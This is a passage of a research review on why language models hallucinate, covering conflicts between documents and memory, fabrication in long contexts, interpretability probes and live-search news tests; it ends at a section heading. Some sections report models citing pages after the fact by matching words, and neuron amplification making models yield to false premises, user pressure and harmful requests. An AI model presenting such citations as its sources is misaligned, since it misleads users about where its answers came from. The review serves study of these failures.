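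*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) includes the exact prompts used in its experiments. One question is "Who directed *Supercock*?" The director of this little-known film was Gus Trikonis, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 names him when asked to rely on its own knowledge. To create a conflict, a program picks another director at random and puts the name into a plain sentence: "The director of *Supercock* is David Nutter." When the next prompt contains only this sentence and the original question, Claude answers "David Nutter".

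In the notation used earlier, only one sentence to the right of the bar is new. It repeats the question's wording and has a name where the answer needs one, so "David Nutter" becomes a very likely continuation. The prompt contains no sign that the sentence might be false.

Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 questions, most about films, books and other creative works. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer. In the second test, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, followed by the false sentence and a remark that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge.

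| Model | False sentence alone | After the model's own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |

The instruction made the largest difference. When the prompt told the models to use only the document, they gave the false answer almost every time. For GPT-5.5, a different instruction reduced the rate to 6% even with the same false sentence in the document, so the model could still use what it learned in training.

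How well known the subject was mattered mainly once a model had committed to an answer. In the second test, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 95% of the least-known subjects but only 71% of the best-known ones. Gemini switched almost every time regardless. A weaker version of this test only reminded the model of its earlier answer, in a prompt that began "You said". This reminder lowered the rate of adopting the falsehood from 85% to 70% for Llama and from 96% to 80% for DeepSeek, but had little effect on the other three models. GPT-5.5 still adopted the falsehood on 98% of the questions it had first answered correctly.

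In many of the other cases, the models did not have a correct answer to begin with. Without documents, GPT-5.5 answered 62% of the questions correctly and DeepSeek V3 about 40%. Following a page is also usually right, since the purpose of searching is to supply information the model lacks.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models trust a supplied page over their own answer. The researchers collected 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and sports records, along with real pages that answered them, and then altered the answers on the pages by various amounts. When the model had answered correctly without the page and the page was wrong, GPT-4o adopted the false value in 61% of cases and Claude 3 Opus in 31%. When the model had answered wrongly and the page was right, the six models tested kept their own answer in only 4% to 7% of cases.

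The previous section left open why a model might read "17:40" and still write the summer time it learned in training. These results suggest this does happen, but much less often than copying a false time from a bad page. By contrast, Wu and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models strongly preferred what they had learned in training. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2026), the abstract of a 2025 keynote, still describes models as often ignoring a context that conflicts with their memory. The newer tests show that whether a model follows the document or its memory depends on the model, the instruction and the form of the conflict.

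Whether a model repeats a falsehood from a document also depends on how believable the falsehood is. One ClashEval question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a psychiatric drug, for agitation. The reference page gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the page. It answered 30 when given the real page and 45 when the page was altered to say 45, but it went back to 20 when the page said 3, 12 or 300. Across the dataset, models were less likely to follow a page the further its value lay from their own answer, and more likely to follow it when they had given their own answer a low probability. Models are therefore most likely to copy a moderately wrong number about an obscure subject, such as an out-of-date ferry time.

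The two studies gave models different kinds of false text, so GPT-5.5's 98% does not show that newer models are more likely than GPT-4o to accept false information. Wu and colleagues used passages from real pages and included absurd values, while Jeripity Venkata used single sentences, most of them with a believable wrong name.

Two pages can also contradict each other, as the ferry company's timetable and the July blog do. In LIT-RAGBench, Claude Sonnet 4 identified the inconsistency in every such task and declined to answer. Many other models relied on one source without comparing it with the rest.

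*Memory vs. Context?* (2026) also notes that the network components behind these choices can switch roles after a slight change in the conflict. It lists a further type of conflict, in which parts of a model's own knowledge disagree, so that differently worded questions get different answers. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (July 2026), Hu, Tong and colleagues propose that a strong association from training can also outweigh a decisive detail in the question. In their example, a question describes a physicist who did not formulate special relativity and offers Albert Einstein and Enrico Fermi as answers. A model may choose Einstein because of his link with relativity, even though "not" rules him out.

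The researchers wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a description that fits both scientists, followed by a fact that excludes one of them. Given only the two names, the models had error rates ranging from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning. When the prompt also contained both scientists' profiles, six of the eight set-ups made no errors, and the worst had an error rate of 3.4%.

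Many of the errors occurred even though the model could state the deciding facts. Hu and colleagues also asked about those facts separately. In 61% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6, on its low reasoning setting, chose the wrong scientist, it answered both separate questions correctly. A page can therefore help even when a model already has the facts, because it puts them where the model can compare them.

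In a second set of 500 questions, the prompt always contained the decisive detail, but models still made errors. In one question, payroll scans receipts, while the toll agency requires the original for a refund, and the model must say whether to submit the original or a copy to payroll. The correct answer is a copy, but a model chose the original. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong, GPT-5.2 8.8%, Claude 16.2% and DeepSeek 36.4%. Gemini had helped to write the scientist questions and GPT the everyday ones, so the models' ranking is unreliable.

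The proposed cause remains unproven. Models chose the wrong scientist less often when that scientist was the better known, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. Hu and colleagues therefore suspect more specific associations, such as those between a person and an award or institution, but they could not measure these because they had no access to the training data.

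### Distracting passages and long contexts

Extra pages can interfere with an answer even when they don't contradict it. When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to each question, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus became less accurate overall and more often gave an answer that matched neither the altered page nor their original answer. They also copied fewer falsehoods, because they relied less on any single page.

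Thakur and colleagues found similar drawbacks. Models given ten passages instead of five were less likely to reply that they lacked the answer. The study's questions began with short stories about the player's situation, and one about jumping a fence on horseback led the search towards familiar pages about horses. Removing these stories from both the search and the prompt made all ten models tested more likely to reply that they lacked the answer.

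More text does not necessarily add information. Joren and colleagues found that raising the limit on context length from 2,000 to 6,000 tokens somewhat increased the share of contexts with enough information to answer the question, but raising it to 10,000 made almost no difference.

Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested much longer contexts. A program fills a database with invented facts and uses templates to turn them into documents, so the correct answers are known in advance and no model can have learned them in training. Some questions are about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, or about a detail that a particular document leaves out, so any specific answer to them is a fabrication.

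With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best of 35 models fabricated answers to 1.19% of such questions, and other strong models did so for 5–7%. Fabrication nearly tripled at 128,000 tokens, and at 200,000 every model exceeded 10%. Only 26 of the models were tested at 128,000 tokens and 11 at 200,000, so part of the difference between lengths could reflect which models were tested. But individual models also did worse with more text. GLM 4.5's overall accuracy, for example, fell from about 97% at 32,000 tokens to 87% at 128,000.

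The effect varies widely between models. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), an earlier study with the same method, found that GLM-4.6's fabrication rate rose from 10.2% to 78.6% as the context grew. Qwen3-Next 80B's rate fell from 40.9% at 32,000 tokens to 9.6% at 128,000, then rose to 15.2% at 200,000. A model can also be good at finding facts and still invent them. In Roig's tests at 32,000 tokens, Qwen3 235B answered about 89% of all questions correctly but fabricated answers to more than a fifth of the questions that had no answer. Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, tested only models with downloadable weights, so the results do not cover Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's GPT models.

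The position of the answer can matter as well as the length of the text. Researchers test this by moving the same fact to the beginning, middle or end of a long context and leaving the rest unchanged. Mishra and colleagues trace the "lost in the middle" effect to an experiment by Liu and colleagues, published in 2024. The size of the effect in current models is uncertain. It cannot explain why models in Roig's tests invented details about people and things absent from the documents, because there was no relevant line to overlook. But in the ferry example, a model might well miss the Sunday column if the timetable were the sixth of twelve pages.

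### Citations added after the fact

A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a page that seems to match it, so a citation does not always show where a statement came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*.

In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a model names Berlin as the capital of Germany. One retrieved page states the same, and another states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model cites the second page, a reader who opens the link will see that it doesn't support the statement. If the model cites the first, the citation is correct, but the reader cannot tell whether the model used the page to produce the answer or only matched the page to the answer afterward. They call a citation faithful only if the page both supports the statement and helped to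 produce it. This definition is stricter than the one in the earlier ferry table, where "faithful" required only support.

Some systems are designed to write the answer first and add all their citations afterward, using a separate step to find matching pages. Wallat and colleagues investigated whether a system that produces citations along with its answer also adds them after the fact. They tested Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents and cite them, on questions from real users, with pages from Wikipedia.

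The researchers recorded Command R+'s answer to a question, along with its citations. They took a short cited phrase, such as "Emperor Penguin", and pasted it onto the end of a different page, where it had no factual context. They then asked the question again with the altered page among the documents. If Command R+ now cited that page for the phrase, it had probably matched words instead of relying on what the page said.

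Command R+ cited the page with the added phrase in 12% of cases when the researchers had picked that page at random. It did so in 57% of cases when it had earlier judged the page relevant but not cited it, and in 55% when it had cited the page for something else. These percentages cover only the cases in which the model repeated the original phrase, which it did 63–70% of the time.

In one condition, Command R+ cited 57% of the deliberately altered pages. Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57% of citations lacking faithfulness, which overstates the result because the experiment did not directly measure ordinary citations. The model may also have drawn on the original page and cited the altered one as an extra. The researchers acknowledge that confirming their interpretation would require looking inside the model as it writes. The test shows that a system can choose citations by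 matching words, but it covers only one model from 2024 and is weak evidence about how often current chatbots do so.

Such matching would explain some of the content-grounding failures described earlier. A model might remember 19:15 from the summer timetable and then look for a page to cite. The company's fares page mentions Sundays, ferries and Skell Island, so it looks like a match. The link works and leads to the right website, but the model didn't get the time from that page, and the page could not have corrected it.

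### From causes to frequencies

These experiments are good at identifying causes because so little changes between runs. If Claude names Trikonis in one run and Nutter after a single sentence is added, the added sentence caused the change. When supplying the scientists' profiles removes nearly all the errors, it shows that the models could compare the facts once they had them. Causes are harder to identify from a log of a chatbot's mistakes, because the query, the pages and the wording all vary at once.

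The same control makes the error rates a poor guide to everyday use. Every document in Jeripity Venkata's conflict tests was false, and almost a third of the *DeclineCraft* questions had no available answer. Hu and colleagues deliberately paired scientists who were easy to confuse. If a model copied 98% of the false pages it met, copying would make about 1% of its answers wrong if one answer in a hundred depended on a false page, and nearly 20% if one in five did. The 98% figure comes from laboratory tests, but those tests don't measure how many everyday answers depend on a false page.

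A product's instructions can also change how often a model makes unsupported claims about missing parts. A one-sentence instruction cut Claude Haiku 4.5's rate from 71% to zero, and chatbots run on developers' own instructions, which differ from those in the experiments. Jeripity Venkata warns that results from artificial conflicts may not carry over to working systems. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are among the strongest models in these tests, but their developers have since released more capable ones.

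## Studies of what happens inside the network

When a model has the winter timetable in its context and still writes the summer ferry time, the answer alone does not show what went wrong. The model may have missed the right line, or it may have found it but given more weight to what it learned in training. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for signs of which happened in the numbers the network computes before it answers.

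### Reading activations and changing them

A language model's network, a transformer, is a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each token in the context has its own long list of numbers, and every layer adds to those numbers through two kinds of component. Attention heads carry information from one token to another, for example from a name to the end of a question about it. Feed-forward layers work on one token at a time. They contain thousands of units called neurons and seem to hold much of the model's parametric knowledge. The numbers these components produce are called activations. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt.

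The simplest way to read activations is with a probe, a small classifier. Researchers train it on activations from many labelled prompts to predict the label, such as whether the model answered correctly. The probe defines a direction, and the further the activations lie along it, the more likely the label is. Researchers often score probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example with the label above a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Researchers can also train a second network to break activations into "features", patterns that often match a recognisable concept, such as Texas or first names.

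A successful probe shows only a correlation. If a model is often wrong about obscure people, a probe for wrong answers may simply detect obscurity, and the model may make no use of the same information. The needle of a fuel gauge tracks the petrol in the tank, but pushing the needle up will not make the car go further. To find out whether activations affect the answer, researchers change them while the model runs and leave the prompt alone. One method adds a direction d with a chosen strength α:

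new activations = old activations + α × d

Researchers can also switch a component off or paste in activations from another prompt. If the answer changes as predicted, and a random change of the same size has no such effect, the activations they changed must play some part in producing the answer.

In Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues altered internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. The model normally completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". When they suppressed the features for Texas and switched on those for California, it wrote "Sacramento".

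### How a half-familiar name leads to an answer

The same team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handles names it has no facts about. Without the chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and replied that it could not find a definitive record of him.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. Features active in any exchange between a user and the assistant switch this group on, so the model tends to decline by default. An unfamiliar name strengthens this tendency. Other features raise the probability of naming a sport, but in Batkin's case they are too weak to overcome it. A question about Michael Jordan activates features connected with Jordan, which switch on "known answer" features. These suppress the "can't answer" group, and the model writes "Basketball".

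Interventions mostly supported this account. Switching on the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, and suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes made it answer with words such as "Hypothetical". But switching on the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the Jordan question. The researchers also had to push features far beyond their usual strength to get interesting effects, so they think they have found only part of the mechanism.

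A model can give a false answer when it recognizes a name but doesn't know the requested fact. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked for one by Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher who worked on the study, it declined to answer. Several "known answer" features were weakly active for Karpathy, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline for him too. Karpathy's name had evidently weakened the model's tendency to decline, even though it had no correct title to give. Once it had started to answer, a famous paper from his field was a likely continuation.

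This may help explain the invented references that Kalai and Vempala's statistics could not account for. It also fits Fan and colleagues' finding that models abstain more readily when asked about made-up works than about real but obscure ones.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar mechanism in smaller models with downloadable weights. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. One feature responded to known names of all four kinds, such as "Yellow Submarine", and another to unknown ones, such as "Turquoise Submarine".

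The researchers then asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, which has about two billion weights, 100 questions about unknown names. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made it decline nearly all of them. Removing the feature's direction from the weights made it decline far less often. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly, though in one case it made the model invent details about Wilson Brown, a non-existent player it had previously declined to describe. The researchers also tested random features for comparison. The effects were weaker in the 9B version of Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

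Ferrando and colleagues found these features in the base model, before chat training. Post-training therefore seems to have taught the model to decline to answer by using a distinction it had already learned in pretraining. The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in the later heads that normally retrieve facts about it.

Models also make up answers more often for some kinds of fact than for others. *Relational Linearity is a Predictor of Hallucinations* (2026) tested four models with questions about invented names, covering 15 kinds of fact. For some kinds, a single linear formula can roughly convert a model's representation of a name into an answer, and it gives a result even when the name is invented. The better such a formula fitted, the more often the models made up an answer instead of declining, with correlations between 0.58 and 0.84.

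Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found a different order of events in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* covers questions with no definite answer, passages that lack the answer and sets of documents with a necessary one removed. The researchers compared two scores just before the model wrote its first token:

margin = score of the likeliest token that starts an answer − score of the likeliest token that starts an abstention

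The sign of the margin matched the model's behaviour in 97.6% of cases. The margin tended to be lower for unanswerable questions, but it still favoured answering for 27% of them. Components that promote answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promote abstention acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, the tendency to decline comes first. The two studies used different models and methods, so both findings may be correct for the models examined.

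Strengthening the late components up to threefold reduced unwarranted answers from 29.6% to 19.7% but increased needless abstentions from 32.0% to 41.5%. A small classifier that used the same components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin, and reduced needless abstentions to 12.7%. A classifier that used randomly chosen components was no more accurate than the margin. The selected components thus held useful information that the models' own choices did not reflect. Their exact roles are less clear, because switching off the components that supposedly promote answering made the models answer more often.

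### Copying from the page or recalling from training

When a page is in the context, the network can draw on it as well as on what it learned in training. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) examines how these two sources compete in Llama 2 7B. It studies faithfulness errors that occur even though the retrieved documents are accurate and relevant, using answers in which people had marked such errors by hand.

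One measure estimates how much information an attention head takes from the page, by comparing the token being written with the parts of the page that the head attends to most. The other estimates how much stored knowledge a feed-forward layer adds, by measuring how far the layer changes the probabilities for the next token. In answers with errors, 1,006 of the model's 1,024 attention heads took less from the page, on average, than in answers without errors, and the later feed-forward layers added more stored knowledge. The heads most closely associated with errors were often "copying heads", which carry text forward from earlier in the context.

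In the next experiment, disturbing the copying heads made error-free answers less probable, and so did amplifying the later feed-forward layers. Doing the same to other heads and layers had a much smaller effect. The copying heads usually attended to the right part of the page, but the information was lost before it reached the answer.

This suggests how a model could read "17:40" and write "19:15". A copying head carries forward 17:40, the winter time, but later layers add so much weight to 19:15, the summer time, that the model writes that instead. If damaging a component makes good answers less likely, the component matters, but it did not necessarily cause the original errors. Better evidence comes from Sun and colleagues, who got more truthful answers from Llama models by strengthening the copying heads and weakening the later feed-forward layers.

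The researchers acknowledge that their measures are approximate. A feed-forward layer may change the next token's probabilities for reasons unrelated to stored facts. Llama 2 is also an old model, and in the tests described in the previous section, newer models usually copied the page even when it was wrong.

Language models may rely on a small share of their attention heads to retrieve facts from long contexts. Wenhao Wu and colleagues found in 2025 that fewer than 5% of heads do this, and that models need these heads to answer accurately (cited in Brzezinka, 2026, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*).

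### Neurons linked to false answers

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons that predict errors. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. They kept 1,000 questions that a model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without abstaining. They trained a classifier to predict errors using as few neurons as possible. It selected fewer than one neuron in a thousand, which the researchers named H-neurons, for "hallucination-associated".

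On new trivia questions, classifiers using H-neurons identified false answers with 70–84% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Classifiers using the same number of randomly chosen neurons reached 56–68%, so some of the information is spread widely through the network. The H-neuron classifiers also worked on biomedical questions and mostly worked on questions about invented things, where accuracy was 96.7% for Llama 3.3 70B but only 43.1%, worse than guessing, for Llama 3.1 8B.

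Gao and colleagues then multiplied the activations of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Larger factors generally made the models more compliant. The models more often accepted a question's false premise, such as that cats have feathers, followed misleading text in the context, and gave in when a user disputed a correct answer or made a harmful request. There were exceptions, including a small model that became more compliant at first and then less so. Even so, the interventions link these neurons to a general tendency to go along with the prompt. If models with web search have the same tendency, it could contribute both to invented details and to errors copied from inaccurate pages.

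The neurons also predicted errors in the models before post-training, and post-training changed these neurons relatively little. This agrees with the mathematical theory that false answers begin in pretraining, although later training may still change how often they occur.

Two studies from 2026 make H-neurons look less distinctive. For *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on six subjects in five models. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training but only 0.563 on the others. Some of the tasks, such as judging the sentiment of financial news or finding security flaws in code, involve little recall of facts, so the drop may partly reflect differences between kinds of error.

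In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) repeated the method on two small models. Detection worked again, with an AUROC from 0.61 to 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model closely tracked neurons that the classifier had left out, and no neuron was selected on all three sets of questions. The selected neurons seem to be a sample of a larger group that carries the same information.

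Switching off nine H-neurons lowered that model's accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%. Because the drop was statistically significant, Cavus and colleagues treat it as confirmation that the neurons have a causal effect. But if the neurons mainly produced false answers, switching them off should have raised accuracy. Switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so only about one percentage point of the drop was specific to H-neurons.

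### Familiarity, truth and the answer

Some critics hold that nothing inside a language model distinguishes true output from false. This claim matters for the argument, discussed later, that chatbots produce "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense. Testing the claim requires separate evidence on whether the network has a signal of familiarity, whether it has a signal of truth, and whether either signal affects the answer.

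There is strong evidence that models' activations distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Brzezinka tested four Polish models called Bielik, with 1.5 to 11 billion weights, on famous, obscure and invented athletes, cities, writers and musicians. Probes that read the activations before the answer began separated famous from invented names almost perfectly (AUROC 0.99–1.00). The signal was as clear in the smallest model as in the largest.

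Accuracy was far lower. Under a strict standard that required all five answers to be correct, the smallest model succeeded for none of the 42 famous athletes and the largest for 19. A more lenient standard raised these numbers to 6 and 33. Small models often identified an athlete correctly and then invented an achievement, such as a world title for the footballer Robert Lewandowski. Among the famous athletes, probes were much less reliable at separating correct answers from false ones. In some models, it worked better to check whether five answers to the same question agreed, which gave an AUROC of up to 0.87.

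*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model can produce a falsehood by recalling a real association, much as it recalls a correct fact. Barack Obama's name often appears near "Chicago", where he lived and worked, so a model may write that he was born there, although he was born in Honolulu. If the model has no information about a Brenda Johnston and writes that she was born in Portland, it has no such association to draw on.

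To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the name to the end of the prompt. If this changed the predicted answer more than it changed correct answers on average, they classed the error as associated with the name. The table shows their results. The detection and popularity figures are from Llama 3 8B.

| | Error associated with the name | Error not associated with the name |
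|---|---|---|
| Example | Obama was born in Chicago | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland |
| AUROC for telling the error from a correct answer | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusals after training to decline such questions | 33% | 82% |
| Share of answers about the least-known subjects | 1% | 94% |
| Share of answers about the best-known subjects | 14% | 34% |

Cheang and colleagues point out that this way of sorting makes associated errors resemble correct answers in one respect by design. They report that other interventions, on the representations of the name and of the final token, showed the same resemblance. They conclude that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, not whether the result is true.

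Other researchers have looked for a signal of truth itself, usually by giving a model true and false sentences to read. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark against a baseline that used only the wording of the sentences. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers separated true from false translations of Spanish words with 97% accuracy, compared with 49% for the baseline. This is hard to explain unless different subjects share some signal. But probes trained only on "larger than" sentences did badly on "smaller than" sentences, with 7% accuracy in a model with 13 billion weights and 55% in one with 70 billion.

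In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) found that a probe's accuracy depends on the layer it is trained on. They trained probes on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France." Probes from early layers worked almost perfectly on these but misclassified almost all negated sentences, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia." These probes may have detected whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers handled negation well but did worse on statements that required counting or several steps of arithmetic.

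Recognising a false sentence in the prompt also differs from detecting an error in the model's own answer. Ferrando and colleagues found a feature in a small Gemma model that separated the model's correct answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The same feature responds to news reports about undisclosed information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation.

Even a clear internal signal that a name is unfamiliar may have little effect on what the model writes. Brzezinka checked 2,520 answers about athletes, two-thirds of them about obscure or invented people, and found two refusals and one hedged reply, although the models' activations separated the famous names from the invented ones. The prompt asked for a one-sentence answer, which may have discouraged the models from declining. A developer could add a rule that makes a model decline when a name is unfamiliar. *Graded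 Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) warns that such a rule would make the model abstain more often on little-known subjects, and that changing activations can suppress abstention as easily as induce it.

Many false answers, especially about unfamiliar names, look different from true ones inside the network, so the claim that models have no internal difference between true and false output is too strong. The claim holds up better when a model recalls a misleading association about a familiar subject, because current methods find little that reliably separates such an error from a correct answer.

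### Small models and short questions

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 15 billion weights, because researchers outside the large companies need models they can download and have enough computing power to run. Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial model, but it dates from October 2024 and was Anthropic's lightweight model at the time. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

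The questions in these studies usually had a single fact as the answer, and the researchers often took their measurements before the model wrote anything. A chatbot that works through several steps and then writes five paragraphs can make errors at many more points. Probes can also fail on new material that closely resembles what they were trained on. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), probes for true and false medical answers still mostly worked when the style of language changed, but failed when they were trained on one collection of exam questions and tested on another.

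A model with web search also has to choose whether to search. A familiar name might make a search less likely in the same way that it makes a model less likely to decline to answer, but these experiments could not test this because the models had no search engine.

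## Tests with live web search: whether models search, what they find and what they write

Asking a model questions with search switched on tests the whole process, from deciding whether to search to writing the answer. Researchers have less control than in laboratory tests because the web keeps changing, but the conditions are closer to ordinary use.

### Whether the model searches at all

On 3 January 2026, hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, Wired asked four chatbots why the United States had invaded Venezuela and captured its leader. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." Gary Marcus quotes more of the answer in *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*, including a passage that attributed the "confusion" to things like sensational headlines and misinformation on social media. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, also got it wrong,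 while Gemini and Claude got it right.

Claude nearly made the same mistake. According to Wired's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first wrote that no invasion had happened as of January 2025, when its training data ended. It then ran a search, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events. According to an extract in Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro*, Wired used the free, default version of each service, so paid versions might have done better.

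Wired called the denials "expected behavior", because ChatGPT's training data ended in September 2024. *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), rejects that explanation. For the article, researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center put the same question to ChatGPT on 5 January, and this time it searched and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so CJR attributes the failure to inconsistent decisions about when to search. By 5 January there was also far more coverage to find, and OpenAI may have adjusted the product, so the comparison can't show exactly what changed. But Claude's training data was out of date too, and a search was enough to correct its answer.

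Searching takes time and computing power, so chatbots don't do it for every question. Automated systems select the tools for each question, and companies do not disclose how these systems work. The systems can fail for reasons unrelated to the model's knowledge. A Perplexity spokesperson told Wired that the question about Maduro had triggered a "likely fraud" flag, which CJR takes to mean that Perplexity's system used less computation on the answer.

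The denials resemble the knowledge conflicts described earlier, except that the conflicting statement came from the user. Nothing in ChatGPT's training data described an invasion, and without a search, the only evidence of one in its context was the user's question. Maduro's name is also very familiar, which fits the suggestion that familiarity makes a model less likely to search, though one case is not enough to test this.

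*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring how often chatbots skip a search they need, which neither Wired nor the Tow Center measured. The researchers asked six models about the day's news and found at least one link in 84.7% to 98.3% of answers, depending on the model. These are not rates of search use, because a model can search without citing anything. The prompts also stated the date and asked for sources, both strong hints to search.

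In the study, five of the models answered 89–97% of the questions about US and Canadian news correctly with search, but only 51–61% with search disabled. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, went from 0.8 errors a day to 12.2, out of 25 questions. Even the lower scores overstate how well the models can answer without search, because each question came with five possible answers and a random guess would be right a fifth of the time.

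### Whether it finds the right page

Every day from 9 to 22 February 2026, Gemini 3 Flash wrote 25 multiple-choice questions from that day's articles on each of six BBC News services (English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish), for a total of 2,100. Each question asked for a detail from an article, such as the city that hosted the second round of peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. The wrong options were plausible, and some were close to the right figure or true of a different person.

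| Model | Correct answers | Answers with at least one link |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | 98.3% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 96.2% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 97.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | 86.2% |

These scores are high for events that had been in the news for a day or less. Earlier systems reached about 60% on a similar English-language test in 2022 and the low 80s in 2024. The table also shows that links are a poor sign of accuracy, since GPT-5 included one in nearly every answer but came fifth.

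Real users do not supply five answer options with their questions. On 6 April, Suzgun and colleagues ran one day's questions both with the options and without them. Accuracy fell from 86.9% with options to about 70% without them. The drop ranged from 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro to 22 for GPT-4o mini, but the models' ranking did not change. Options can help a model recover from a poor search, because a model that finds a figure that is not on the list has reason to look again.

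All six models did worst in Hindi, averaging 79.3% compared with 88.9–91.3% for the other languages. One Hindi article gave India's share of the world's merchant sailors as 7%, but models answered from English-language sources that put it at 10–12%. Across the Hindi questions, the models cited English Wikipedia more often than any Hindi-language news outlet. A similar error occurred in the ferry example, where a shortened query led to a company sailing from another harbour.

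Part of the gap may come from the test itself. The researchers sent every query from servers in the United States, which may have made English pages rank higher in the results. BBC Hindi also carries more local, transport and education stories, and the models did worse on these in every language. The models still did worse in Hindi when the researchers compared only education stories.

To find the causes, three language models sorted the 1,497 errors into eight categories, with the majority deciding.

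| Cause | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| The search found nothing useful | 38.8% |
| The model used a related source with different details | 32.7% |
| The model had the right information but gave a malformed answer | 9.2% |
| The model's own reasoning or beliefs overrode the evidence | 8.2% |
| The model attached the fact to the wrong person, place or organisation | 4.5% |
| The model misread the right source | 3.3% |
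| The model confused dates or dropped a qualifier such as "proposed" | 3.3% |

The sorting is rough, since all three agreed on only 54.5% of the errors, but the pattern is clear enough to support the paper's main conclusion that finding the right source is harder for these models than reading it. Excluding malformed answers, causes that arise after retrieval account for 289 errors in 12,600 answers, or about 2%. This matches the experiments with supplied documents, where models usually repeated what was on the page. These results don't show that search engines alone are at fault, because the models write the queries and choose which results to rely on.

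Suzgun and colleagues do not regard the use of a related source as hallucination in the usual sense, since the model invents nothing. Some of the answers they rejected were not wrong. For example, an article gave the length of the border between India and Bangladesh as 2,500 miles, slightly less than the standard figure of 4,096 kilometres. The two figures matched different answer options, and the researchers accepted only the one based on the article.

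Access to the BBC may also have affected the ranking. The BBC restricts automated copying of its site and has threatened legal action against AI companies that ignore the restrictions. Grok attributed 28.5% of its answers to the BBC, GPT-5 0.2%, and Claude none. A company that respects the restrictions puts its model at a disadvantage in a test built from BBC articles, although Claude got nine in ten answers right using other sources. Gemini 3 Flash's narrow lead means little because that model wrote the questions.

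### When the question contains a false detail

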